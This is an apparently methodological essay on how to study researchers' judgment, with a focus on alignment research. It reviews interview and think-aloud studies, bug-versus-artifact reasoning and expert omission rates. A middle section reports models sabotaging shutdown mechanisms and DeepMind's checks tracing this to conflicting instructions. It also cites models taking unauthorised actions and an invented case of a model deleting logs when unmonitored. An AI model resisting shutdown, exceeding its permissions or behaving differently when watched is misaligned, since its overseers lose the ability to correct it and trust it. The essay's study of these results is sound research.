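Two studies looked at what teams record once a model is in use. Production systems often fail silently, by making wrong decisions rather than crashing. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used seven focus groups to catalogue the information practitioners capture to validate models and diagnose faults. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Alignment experiments can also fail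 silently, as in the case of the cut-off prompt, so the catalogue may suggest what to log. But people in focus groups describe what their teams generally do, and neither method can follow one person through one case.

Baweja, Jefferson and Fallon (2023) studied work closer to research in *Developing Confidence in Machine Learning Results*, interviewing data scientists at a national laboratory about how they develop confidence in their findings. They, too, asked about a process rather than reconstructing how participants reached a particular result.

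### Deciding which limitations to admit

Researchers also have to decide which weaknesses of a finished project to mention. For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) recruited 30 people to help design exercises for recognising and describing the limitations of research. (This is a different Smith from the one in the DeepMind report.) Twenty were machine-learning researchers who each sent in one of their own papers. The interviewer read the paper beforehand, then spent about 50 minutes with the researcher looking for its limitations as if it had not yet been published. In the later interviews, the researchers followed written prompts while thinking aloud.

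More than half of the participants brought up the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One thought a paper could be rejected for mentioning either too many or too few. Two early-career researchers had heard from their advisors that they admitted too much. Junior researchers had more trouble recognising limitations, partly because so few papers discuss them. Most participants with more than five years' experience felt confident recognising them, but two experienced people who reported no difficulty defined a limitation only in narrow terms such as "lack of generalizability".

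A paper's authors may have discussed a weakness at length and still left it out, so a reader can't conclude from its absence that they missed it. One researcher admitted to omitting limitations that mattered to society because other machine-learning papers don't mention such limitations.

Because each interview was about a real paper, some researchers described specific decisions. One had tested several stopping criteria and chosen one that lowered accuracy but made the method as efficient as possible. Another had evaluated a model on a music dataset that contained only Western music, knowing that this limited the claims the paper could support. The REAL ML team collected these as examples of limitations and did not set out to explain how the researchers weighed them.

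The team disagreed about whether to begin with a list of common types of limitation or with the sources of limitations, such as constraints, surprises and the researcher's own decisions, and tried both. Participants who saw the types first tended to stick to the examples on the list, while those who began with the sources reflected more freely. An interviewer who shows a researcher a list of decision categories too early can expect the researcher to stick to that list too.

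### What people say and what they publish

In *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices*, Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues (2024) used the same categories to code 110 articles from three leading software engineering conferences and interviews with 14 established researchers who apply machine learning in that field.

| Practice | In interviews | In articles |
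|---|---|---|
| Tuning hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) | 78% | 20% |
| Collecting their own data | 64% | 12% |
| Having people judge the model | 64% | 4% |
| Selecting data for quality | 42% | 3% |
| Computing accuracy measures | 28% | 65% |
| Comparing with other approaches | 14% | 47% |

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that researchers often mention some good practices but less often follow them. That may be true, but an interview covers a career and an article covers one project. Suppose that every researcher tunes hyperparameters in one project out of five. The chance that someone with seven projects has done it at least once is

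1 − 0.8⁷ = 0.79

which almost exactly matches the share who mentioned it. The gap in the first row could therefore appear without anyone exaggerating.

Articles also omit some of what researchers do. The coders counted only explicit statements and did not look at the code and data that accompany many papers. In a later batch of 85 articles, 13.3% of journal articles and 2.5% of conference articles described inspecting results by hand. Journal authors may be more careful, but they also have more pages to describe such checks. The interviewees were mostly professors the research team knew, and the team did not compare each interview with the interviewee's own articles.

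The last two rows show the opposite difference. Computing accuracy is so ordinary that most interviewees probably didn't think to mention it, so an interviewer relying on their answers would conclude that it was rare. Because the interviews went through the project stage by stage, from requirements to monitoring, they also covered only practices, not individual decisions.

A survey gave even less detail. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues emailed 769 authors one open question about the best practices they had used, and got 47 usable answers averaging about 260 characters. Three people asked what counted as a best practice, but the team declined to say, to avoid influencing them. This was sound, but the answers mostly show what came to mind first, such as cross-validation and hyperparameter tuning.

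A better comparison would follow REAL ML and ask each researcher about one of their own papers. The interviewer could then check the answers against that paper and the project's run tracker. A practice that appeared in the interview and the tracker but not in the paper would be a gap in reporting. If it appeared only in the interview, the researcher might be describing what they usually do, or what they think they should have done.

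### What a study of alignment researchers can borrow

The REAL ML team's recruitment method is worth copying. They posted a form on social media, and 100 people filled it in. They removed anyone who had not both written and reviewed a machine-learning paper, sorted the rest by experience and location, and drew people at random from each group. This method still favors people who are enthusiastic about the topic, but it stops interviewers from choosing their friends, which is a serious risk in a field as small as alignment research.

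*Who's the Leader?* chose its comparison group of beginners by asking students to judge for themselves whether they were familiar with machine learning but not expert. A short qualifying task would be more reliable. When the REAL ML team wanted people to use the exercises on papers in progress, they recruited only from their own institutions and close collaborators. An alignment lab would probably also need someone on the inside to run any part of the study that involves unpublished work.

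The steering study offers a good model for a shared task. It used failures with known causes, and participants worked first without the new tool and then with it. Four changes would make it more useful for studying judgment:

- Use harder cases. One participant asked for a problem they really couldn't solve without the tool, and a pilot could weed out any case that everybody solves.
- Vary the order of the tasks, so that practice doesn't look like a difference between them.
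- Leave questions about strategy until the end.
- List possible tests in random order, so that the software doesn't suggest which to try first.

Existing codebooks need more additions. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues described every practice by its input, technique and purpose, and this scheme also works for a single decision. The table applies it to the researcher's decision, in the invented probe project, to score the plain and negated statements separately, and adds what the scheme lacks.

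| Field | Taken from | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | The probe's answers on the city statements |
| Technique | Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | Score plain and negated statements separately |
| Purpose | Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | Find out what the probe is responding to |
| Cue | Critical decision method | 58% is too far from 50% to be luck |
| Options, and who named them | Critical decision method | Drop the probe (he did) |
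| Expected result | KEKADA, the program modelled on Krebs | Not recorded |
| Hypothesis dropped | To be added | He had chosen the wrong layer |
| What ended it | To be added | 31 runs at other layers, with a best score of 59% |

The last two fields are the hardest to fill from an interview, because people describing a success tend to leave out the explanations that turned out to be wrong, as this researcher did at first. The run tracker can help fill them.

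## Finding out how researchers tell a real effect from an artifact or a bug

Someone looking at an odd result has to decide whether it is a real effect, an artifact, or the product of a bug. An artifact is a result produced by the measurement or set-up rather than by the property it is taken to show. A bug is an error like the cut-off instructions in the invented case of the deleted logs. Running the experiment again only shows whether the result was a fluke, because a bug in the code or a badly worded prompt will still be there the second time.

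### What biologists do with odd results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on and recorded the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university. He also interviewed the scientists and read their grant proposals and drafts. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), he and his co-authors analysed 12 of the meetings, four from each laboratory, in which the scientists discussed 165 experiments.

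| | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 417 | |
| Contradicted the scientists' predictions | 223 | 53% of all results |
| Scientists first blamed the method | 196 | 88% of the unexpected results |
| Scientists followed up | 154 | 69% of the unexpected results |
| Appeared again in the follow-up | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| Scientists now gave a theoretical explanation | 51 | 61% of those that appeared again |

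In interviews after the meetings, the scientists indicated that they blamed the method because they knew how often methods go wrong. Of the 154 surprises they followed up, 70 did not appear again. They still blamed the method for 33 of the 84 that did, and came to treat the other 51, a third of those followed up, as real. These counts are only a rough test of the scientists' belief, because they rely on the scientists' own judgments and the 69 surprises never followed up may have been the ones with an obvious fault.

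Repeating an experiment was a useful test for the biologists because many of their errors, such as a wrong incubation temperature, might not recur. Alignment researchers can't rely on repetition in the same way, because most of their errors are in files that stay the same from run to run.

The same team ran an experiment with 32 students, who read about a pill and then saw data on whether patients who took it became happy. The students gave strong data less weight when the pill had no plausible way of working. By the fortieth patient this difference was no longer statistically significant, though it may still have existed.

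### The minutes after someone notices

Laboratory meetings take place some time after a result comes in, but Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, recorded scientists while they were looking at their data. Two astronomers discussed images of a galaxy for 53 minutes, and a physicist thought aloud for 15 minutes about the output of his own simulation. Anomalies made up a third of the things the astronomers remarked on and almost half of those the physicist did.

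The astronomers and the physicist also kept returning to the anomalies. While the same chart was on the screen, the astronomers referred back to each anomaly 7.4 times on average and to each expected feature 1.7 times, compared with 5.0 and 1.2 times for the physicist. Trickett, Trafton and colleagues had analyzed the same recordings earlier, in *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*. There they started a new episode when the topic changed rather than when the chart changed, and the physicist's average for anomalies was 3.0 instead of 5.0. Researchers should therefore choose a rule for dividing up a transcript before they start counting.

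One anomaly was a patch of gas in which no stars seemed to be forming. The astronomers considered three explanations and then agreed to "gloss over it". About 20 minutes later they were still returning to it and had thought of four more explanations, so an observer who stopped recording after "gloss over it" would have got the decision wrong.

The physicist had more faith in his data, except when he couldn't find a peak that he was sure should be there. He then changed the scale of the chart until he could see it. This check was sensible, but he might not have made it if he had expected no peak. An interviewer can look for the same habit by asking a researcher which checks she ran on the last result that pleased her.

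Trickett, Trafton and Schunn (2009), in *How Do Scientists Respond to Anomalies?*, used some of the same recordings and added five experienced Navy weather forecasters and ten meteorology students. After an anomaly, each group tended to do something different:

- The physicists and astronomers imagined a mechanism and played it out. One had built a model of the flow around a submarine, and its output was "not even close" to the experimental data. He wondered whether the experimental curve was an average of something that moved up and down. He then imagined averaging his own output in the same way, and concluded that it probably still wouldn't match.
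- The forecasters changed the weather map in their heads, for instance by adding a front that the computer model had left out.
- The students compared one map with another. They made 1.8 comparisons after each anomaly and almost none before it, but changed the map in their heads no more often than usual.

The students could see that two maps disagreed but were less able to work out which one to believe. If alignment researchers are similar, a beginner who sees a suspicious zero will make another chart, while an experienced colleague will ask what the transcripts would look like if something in the set-up had broken. The groups were small, though, and the difference in how students and forecasters used comparisons was not statistically significant.

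The coding scheme from this work would suit a study of alignment researchers. A coder marks something as anomalous if the speaker calls it odd, questions it, or likens it to something already marked as anomalous. In the remaining cases, the coder can use knowledge of the field or a contrast the speaker draws with something already classified. Two coders reached a kappa of 0.77 on a tenth of the scientists' data.

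### Gao's rule

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, has put a number on the biologists' habit. In a list of lessons from machine-learning research, he wrote that when your own experiment surprises you, you should assume the cause is "80% likely to be a bug" until you have shown otherwise. The figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measured rate, but it is precise enough to use.

Suppose a careful search would catch a bug 70% of the time. Of 100 surprising results, 80 have a bug and 20 don't. The search catches 56 of the 80 and misses 24. That leaves 44 results in which the search found nothing, and 24 of them still have a bug:

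24 / (24 + 20) = 55%

A second, independent search would catch 70% of the remaining 24 and miss about seven:

7.2 / (7.2 + 20) = 26%

So after two searches that find nothing, a researcher should still expect a bug about one time in four. This estimate depends a good deal on the starting figure. The last row below uses the biologists' rate, which counts every problem with the method as a bug.

| Chance of a bug at the start | After one clean search | After two | After three |
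|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 63% | 34% |
| 80% | 55% | 26% | 10% |
| 67% | 38% | 15% | 5% |

The calculation rests on several assumptions that rarely hold in practice. One is that all bugs are equally easy to find, but the first search will catch the easy ones. If the second search catches only 30% of the bugs that survived the first, the chance of a bug falls to 46%, not 26%. If the second search is the same person rereading the same code, it may catch nothing new, in which case the chance stays at 55%.

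The calculation also assumes that a search never raises a false alarm. Anyone who reads several thousand lines of research code will probably find some fault, but that fault may not have caused the surprising result. The researcher has found the cause only if the result goes away when she fixes the fault.

The most serious assumption is that a result without a bug is real, when it could be an artifact. Suppose the 20 results without a bug include ten artifacts. Searching the code does not remove those, so after two clean searches the chance that the effect is real is 37%, not 74%. One reader of Gao's list made a similar point when he suggested adding results from random-matrix theory to the 80%. That theory describes patterns that appear in large tables of random numbers, and a researcher can mistake these patterns for a discovery even if her code has no bugs.

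### Why a model resisted being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotage the mechanism for shutting them down. The models were partway through a series of maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. One possible explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team looked for a duller one, mainly using the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The write-up gives the checks in this order:

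1. Rebuild the test. In 1,000 runs, the model accepted the shutdown straight away, by asking for the next problem, only 7% of the time. The team counted any other action as a failure, including an attempt to save its answers. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.
2. Warn the model in advance that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply. The figure rose to 84%.
3. Read the model's reasoning in the runs that failed. Each time, the text mentioned completing the maths task or not losing progress on it.
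4. Rewrite the instructions to make clear that accepting shutdown takes precedence over everything else. The figure reached 100%.
5. Raise the stakes by telling the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. It still complied every time.
6. Try the new instructions on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Both complied in all 500 runs.
7. Go back to the original instructions, but send the shutdown message after the model has submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

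The team concluded that the test could not provide good evidence of self-preservation, because conflicting instructions had such a strong effect. The seventh check is the most convincing, since it leaves the instructions alone and removes only the conflict. The fourth is weaker because it changed two things. The model sometimes issued no command because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, and the scoring rule counted that as a failure. The team had noticed this, so the new instructions also told the model to keep asking for the next problem. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from avoiding this scoring error.

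The fifth check depends on the model treating the threat as real. In a third of the failures in the original test, the model's reasoning included the suggestion that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after the warning, but 89% of them included the same suggestion.

A commenter on the post objected that today's models follow explicit instructions closely, so an instruction that stops a behaviour doesn't show what caused it. A model could reason that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, yet still obey a clear order. A member of the team replied that such reasoning about a single task was enough to explain the results. He no longer considered them evidence of a general drive to survive, though he didn't claim to have ruled one out.

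In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade tried increasingly clear instructions, the last of which was to take priority over "literally any other instruction". Shutdown resistance fell but did not disappear. When Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer wording, it worked less well than their own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism, and the wording of the instruction affected how often they did so. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. A Palisade researcher later wrote that he and Nanda agree that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

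Whether a result is real depends on the claim it is used to support. Models do sometimes block the shutdown, but as evidence of a wish to survive, the result was largely an artifact of the test. Any study of how researchers judge surprises has to specify the claim for each result, because otherwise two experts could give opposite answers and both be right.

Lynch and colleagues reported in 2025 that models take more unauthorised actions when their goals conflict with someone else's or when they face a threat, and *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports effects in the same direction. This agreement makes a bug in the earlier code less likely. It is weaker evidence against an artifact, because the two studies used similar test environments and might share a flaw.

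Published cases of bugs are harder to find, presumably because a bug caught in time rarely leads to a paper, but researchers do mention them informally. One reader of Gao's list ran several experiments and concluded that attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, did not do much. It turned out attention had not been set up properly.

### A task with known causes

The seven checks above are the ones that Google DeepMind's team chose to publish, in an order that makes sense to a reader. The write-up doesn't say which checks the team considered and skipped, or how confident anyone was after each one. A lab could find out such things by giving researchers a set of surprising results whose causes it already knows. Some of the cases in the set could be these:

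| What the researcher sees | Claim | Cause | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deletes the log in 31 of 100 runs, but never when it is told about monitoring | Monitoring stops the deletions | Bug: the software cut off the list of commands | Read the end of a monitored prompt |
| A model's error jumps again and again during training | Small transformers train unstably on this task | Bug: the learning rate never stops rising, as a viewer suspected in Nanda's recording | Plot the learning rate |
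| A model tries to avoid being shut down | The model wants to survive | Artifact: two instructions conflict | Send the shutdown message after the task |
| A probe picks out false statements 94% of the time | The probe detects whether the model treats a statement as true | Artifact: the probe responds to whether two names belong together | Score plain and negated statements separately |
| A circuit with two connections does almost as well as the known one with 11 | Two connections are enough on these inputs | Real, as Thomas Kwa found | See whether the component behind the missing connections ever changes its output |

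The set needs several more real effects, or researchers will soon learn to answer "bug". These are the hardest cases to supply, because the study team has to be sure of them. It could train a behaviour into a model on purpose, or use an effect that unconnected groups have reproduced with different code. Twelve cases, four with each kind of cause, would take about three hours at 15 minutes each, so they should be spread over two sessions. Each case would go like this:

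1. The researcher sees the chart, the claim and a one-page description of the experiment. She gives a percentage for each of the three explanations, adding up to 100.
2. She thinks aloud and asks for any check she likes, without seeing a list.
3. The observer hands over the saved result or file and tells her how many hours the check would have cost. If nobody prepared that check, the observer notes the request.
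4. She gives new percentages and asks for another check.
5. She stops when she would be willing to tell a colleague which explanation is right, or when she has spent ten hours' worth of checks.

A record of the older researcher's minute with the deleted logs might look like this:

| What he asked for | What he said | Bug | Artifact | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | "None at all?" | 70% | 15% | 15% |
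| Five monitored transcripts | "It never even tries" | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| The end of the instructions | "There's no command list" | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The order of the columns matters when someone codes the recording. If the researcher says "none at all?" before he asks for the transcripts, the zero can count as a cue for that check. If he first mentions the zero when the observer replays the recording, his remark is an explanation given afterward.

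Asking for percentages could change how people think, because by Ericsson and Simon's theory it makes them work out something they wouldn't otherwise have said. To test this, each researcher could give percentages throughout half of the cases and only at the end of each of the others. If she asks for noticeably more checks, or different ones, when she gives percentages throughout, then giving them is affecting her behaviour.

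### Scoring accuracy and calibration

The simplest measure of accuracy is whether the explanation with the highest final percentage was the right one. The Brier score also takes confidence into account. For each explanation, take the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for the right explanation, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. Suppose someone finishes on 70% bug, 20% artifact and 10% real. If there was a bug, she scores

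0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14

and if the effect was real, she scores

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34

Lower scores are better. Someone who always gives each explanation a probability of one third scores 0.67, so anyone who scores higher than that would do better to treat the explanations as equally likely.

A well-calibrated researcher is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% confident. Twelve cases are too few to measure one person's calibration. Even with 20 judgments at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated researcher would usually get anywhere from 13 to 19 right. A study of this size can report calibration for a group of experts, but it shouldn't be used to rank individuals.

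The changes in confidence between checks can be more informative than the final answer. If a search for bugs comes up clean, the change implies how many bugs the researcher thinks that kind of search catches:

implied catch rate = 1 − (odds of a bug after / odds of a bug before)

If a researcher's estimated probability that a bug caused the result drops from 80% to 20% after one search finds nothing, her odds have gone from 4 to 0.25, so she is treating the search as if it caught 94% of bugs. The lab can measure the true rate by planting 20 bugs of various kinds and having other people search for them in the same way. If they find 14, the search catches about 70%, and her estimate should have dropped only to about 55%. Few researchers could state a catch rate for reading the prompts or rerunning with a different seed, but they act as if they had one, and it can be calculated from their estimates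 before and after the check.

### Whether the tampered studies could serve

Building such a set takes a lot of work, so borrowing one is appealing. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had language models write up experiments from prominent machine-learning papers as proposals of about 1,000 words each. The models then made a second version of each proposal with one flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. The set has 1,858 pairs, sorted by type of flaw. In the most common type (20.5% of pairs), the tampered version changes something else along with the thing the researchers want to compare.

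These pairs are designed to test whether AI models can judge research. The best models chose the sound version in both presentation orders for 78% to 79% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The pairs could not be used as they are in a study of surprising results, because the proposals have no results, no files for the researcher to open, and no code that could contain bugs.

They could still help with artifacts. A study team could pick a few dozen flaws, run the tampered experiments, and keep the ones that produce a striking but misleading result. That would take far more work than reading the proposals, and many of the flaws would probably make little visible difference. It would take less work to show an expert one tampered proposal and ask how its result could mislead her. Showing her both versions would make the task too easy, since she could look for the difference. AI models were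 also 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored each version separately.

The labels need checking first. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the set is valid, based on reviews of 210 items by people with graduate training in machine learning. But only one person reviewed each item, and that person knew that one version had been tampered with. Most of the rejected items did contain a change to the method, but the reviewer did not think it clearly made the experiment worse.

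It would be a mistake to select hard items by choosing those the AI models got wrong, because these are more likely to be invalid. In the validation study, only 66% of the reviewed items that all three of the strongest models got wrong were valid, compared with 93% of those that at least two got right. It would be better to have two or three experienced researchers judge each candidate item independently and to keep the items they agree on.

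Ebadian and colleagues also mention SPOT, a 2025 collection of real errors from published papers that were later corrected or retracted. These errors are closer to the ones a researcher faces, because the people who made them did not notice them. A study team would have to obtain the original data or code to turn them into cases.

### How the task goes wrong

Researchers who take part will know that somebody has planted bugs, so they will look harder than they do in their ordinary work. Penner and Klahr found in 1996, as Trickett and colleagues recount, that people warned about possible errors in their data repeated the suspect experiments. AI models also did better on the hard tampered pairs when told that one version contained a flaw, and better still when told what type of flaw it was. The task can therefore show how experts search once they are suspicious, but not how often they become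 suspicious.

One way around this is to hide a fault where nobody expects it. The study could present a case as practice with the software and give it an ordinary, reassuring result that comes from broken code. The researchers taking part would have to agree beforehand that some details of the study might be misleading, and the observer should tell them about the fault afterwards. This would work only once per person, and in a small field later participants would hear about it.

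The proportion of bugs among the test cases can also make good judgment look bad. Suppose an expert has learned, correctly, that 80% of surprises in her work are bugs. If only a third of the test cases are bugs, she will start each one with too high an estimate of the chance of a bug, which will lower her score. The observer should either tell everyone the proportion at the start or score only how much each check changes their estimates.

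A case with a known answer is also easier than a live one, because a person must be able to find the answer with the available files and a few hours of work, while some live surprises are never explained. Ebadian and colleagues make a similar point about their pairs, noting that real proposals can have several weaknesses at once and that nobody supplies a sound version for comparison. A researcher in the study also has no stake in the result, so a test case can't reproduce the pressure on Kantamneni and colleagues, who wanted their autoencoders to win.

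For those reasons, the lab should also collect live surprises. When a researcher gets a result she didn't expect, she writes down the three percentages and the first check she plans before she opens anything. If the run list already has a column for expected scores, as KEKADA's method suggests, the lab can see which surprises she failed to report. Three months later, someone who hasn't seen the percentages records what the cause turned out to be.

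The count has to include the unexplained cases. In an invented example, a lab collects 40 surprises in a year, and 25 turn out to be bugs, five artifacts and four real effects, while six remain unexplained. The share of bugs is then between 63% and 78%, depending on how many of the unexplained six were bugs. That range is wide, but it would come from the lab's own work, and the lab could use it in place of Gao's 80%.

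## How much the methods recover and how to measure it

A study team can score a researcher's diagnosis of a planted bug because the cause is known, but her account of how she works is much harder to score. She may leave decisions out or describe them wrongly, and an interview that reduces one problem can make the other worse.

Suppose a recording of the whole week of the invented probe project shows that the researcher made ten decisions. Telling the story unaided, he mentions four of them and adds one that never happened when he says he suspected the negations from the start. By the end of a critical decision interval, he has mentioned seven of the ten, but also three that never happened.

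| | Unaided story | After the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Real decisions he mentions | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Omission rate | 60% | 30% |
| Decisions in his account that never happened | 1 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Inaccuracy | 20% | 30% |

The omission rate is a share of the decisions he made, and the inaccuracy rate is a share of those he reported. The interview recovered three of the six missing decisions but introduced two new errors. Counting only the decisions mentioned would show a success and miss the errors. The best-known figures on experts' accounts are based on such counts.

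### Three surgeons teaching an emergency operation

The clearest measurements come from surgery, where researchers can at least try to list every step. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) is about cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway. Researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation at the University of Southern California, then interviewed them about it. They also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps for scoring everyone.

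| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Left out of the filmed lesson, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts explained *how* to perform only 13% of the 27 actions. The figure for decisions is less reliable than it looks because it comes from three people and five decisions. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the average omission rate would have fallen by about seven points.

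In each interview, the surgeon first described the operation without help (free recall), then answered the questions that cognitive task analysis supplies. On average, the surgeons covered 44% of the list before those questions and 66% after them, so the questions recovered about 40% of what free recall had missed.

The 44% and 66% figures both come from the interview. Adding up the table gives about 40% for the filmed lessons, so sitting down to recall the operation was hardly better than teaching it. Nearly all of the gain over the lessons came from the interview questions.

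### Where the 70% comes from

Swaby and colleagues repeat the claim that experts leave out up to 70% of what they do. That claim draws heavily on *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), in which Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five described it with visual aids and instruments in front of them. The team picked the remaining surgeon at random and used cognitive task analysis for that interview.

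The surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary *decision* steps. Clark and colleagues also use the number for a different result, reporting that the interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the other accounts. Later papers repeat the first figure as 70% of the information a novice needs, or 70% of the steps. A blog post by MindEdge, an online-learning company, turns it into the claim that experts "can't tell you 70% of what they do". The surgeons left steps out, which doesn't mean they couldn't describe them, and the three who taught the cricothyrotomy described a good deal more when asked.

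In an earlier study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching junior doctors colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible, and they reported figures for each surgeon.

| | Said what to do | Explained how to do it | Mentioned the decision |
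|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. On average they left out about 65% of the decisions, close to the 73% and "nearly 70%" found in the other two studies.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sullivan and Clark worked on both the colonoscopy and the shunt studies, and the colonoscopy team belonged to the university where the cricothyrotomy experts taught. The three figures for decisions also come from only about ten surgeons in total.

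The colonoscopy list came from one analyst's interviews with the same three surgeons, so it can't include a decision that none of them mentioned. That makes the omission rate look too low. The list also includes considering glucagon, a drug that relaxes the bowel. A surgeon who never uses glucagon has nothing to mention, yet the scoring would still count an omission, which makes the rate look too high. The scoring sheet had a column for decisions that a surgeon described incorrectly, but the published table gives only the share of decisions described.

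Clinical research offers few other measurements. Swaby and colleagues found only two studies, out of 80, that compared interviews with a gold standard.

The 70% figure applies to surgeons explaining their decisions in a familiar operation without help. An alignment researcher's routine checks may be similar, because she has made them hundreds of times and no longer thinks about them. Choosing a research direction is too rare to become automatic, so gaps in her account of it are more likely to come from forgetting or not wanting to say. A study of research judgment should therefore measure an omission rate for each kind of decision rather than borrow one from surgery.

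### Psychologists who design experiments

David Feldon's studies come much closer to research judgment. Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, compared what people did with what they reported when they designed experiments and evaluated the results. Some were experts in research and some were not. He identified three strategies:

- Begin with a strong prediction from a theory, and interpret the results in relation to it.
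- Begin with a very complex exploratory design, in the hope that some pattern will suggest a hypothesis.
- Keep every design as simple as possible and build up a conclusion from one result after another.

People described these strategies clearly but left out at least 48% of the steps they had taken. An interviewer who gets a clear answer to "how do you approach a problem?" may therefore wrongly think she has what she needs. The researcher with the probe could truthfully say that he keeps things simple and builds up, but a student would still not know what to do after 31 failed runs.

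The 48% is not comparable with the surgical figures because it is a share of the steps that participants took, while the surgical lists contain steps that other surgeons considered necessary. Feldon's way of counting avoids the glucagon problem and suits research better, since two good researchers may reasonably do different things. Feldon's study also covers people at different levels of expertise, so long practice can't be the only reason for the gaps.

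*Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) examined the accuracy of researchers' self-reports. Researchers with varying amounts of experience explained their problem solving while they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more frequent where the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or assessing what kind of situation they were in.

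This is bad news for anyone interviewing researchers, because Klein's account of expertise centres on recognising the situation, and Price and colleagues' account centres on mental models. Interviews may be least reliable on the thinking they are meant to capture. But the finding is an association between two counts, and someone who spends longer on a problem will tend to produce both more abstract thinking and more wrong statements, so it doesn't by itself show that abstract thinking makes people report badly.

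This result is consistent with the views of both Nisbett and Wilson and their critics Ericsson and Simon, because the participants were explaining themselves and not just voicing their thoughts. When planning a study, it is safer to trust reports of what people were attending to, such as "I was looking at the layer plot", than reports of their purpose, such as "I was testing whether the probe generalised".

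### How many experts are enough

Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because work in other fields suggested that two to five experts were enough. They added that nobody knew the right number for surgery. The usual argument for a small number is simple. If each expert independently leaves out half the steps, the chance that all three leave out the same step is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Experts tend to leave out the same steps, though, because they have automated many of the same things. Suppose half the steps are hard to report, and 90% of experts leave out each of these, while 10% leave out each of the others. Each expert still omits half the steps on average, but pooling their accounts helps much less than it would if their omissions were independent.

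| Experts interviewed | Steps still missing if omissions are independent | Steps still missing if experts share the same gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 10.3% |

The split between 90% and 10% is invented, and nobody has measured it for researchers. A lab could measure it by scoring one researcher's account, then the pooled accounts of two, then three. Chao and Salvendy (1994) examined how the number of experts affects the share of knowledge recovered, in tasks that included debugging.

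Instead of setting a number in advance, some teams interview experts until new interviews stop adding anything, which researchers call saturation. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, guidance from two surgical societies, puts the typical number at more than 15 experts but allows saturation to decide. If experts share the same gaps, saturation comes too early. In the right-hand column of the table, a task with 30 decisions still has about nine missing after five interviews. The sixth interview will add only about one, so the team will conclude that it has finished.

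The sixth interview also takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, so that single decision would take most of a working week. The same week would be better spent recording one of the five researchers at work, because a recording can catch habits that all five fail to mention.

Much larger samples are possible. Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted the interviews for a study in which 102 anesthesiologists worked through four simulated emergencies (*Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*). But a large sample of researchers would probably include several ways of doing the same job, and there is no agreed list of correct steps for research. Merging ten accounts into one list may produce a procedure that none of the ten people follows. It is safer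 to score each person's account against that person's own work, and to pool only the decisions that several people demonstrably make.

### Scoring an account without an answer key

One substitute for a gold standard is agreement between observers. Two people who know the field watch the same recording and separately mark the decision points. The points they both mark become a provisional list, and the team scores the researcher's account against it.

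Their overlap also gives an estimate of what both of them missed. Ecologists use the same trick to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose one observer marks 20 decision points and the other marks 18, with 12 in common. The second observer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If she finds 60% of everything, the total is

18 / 0.6 = 30

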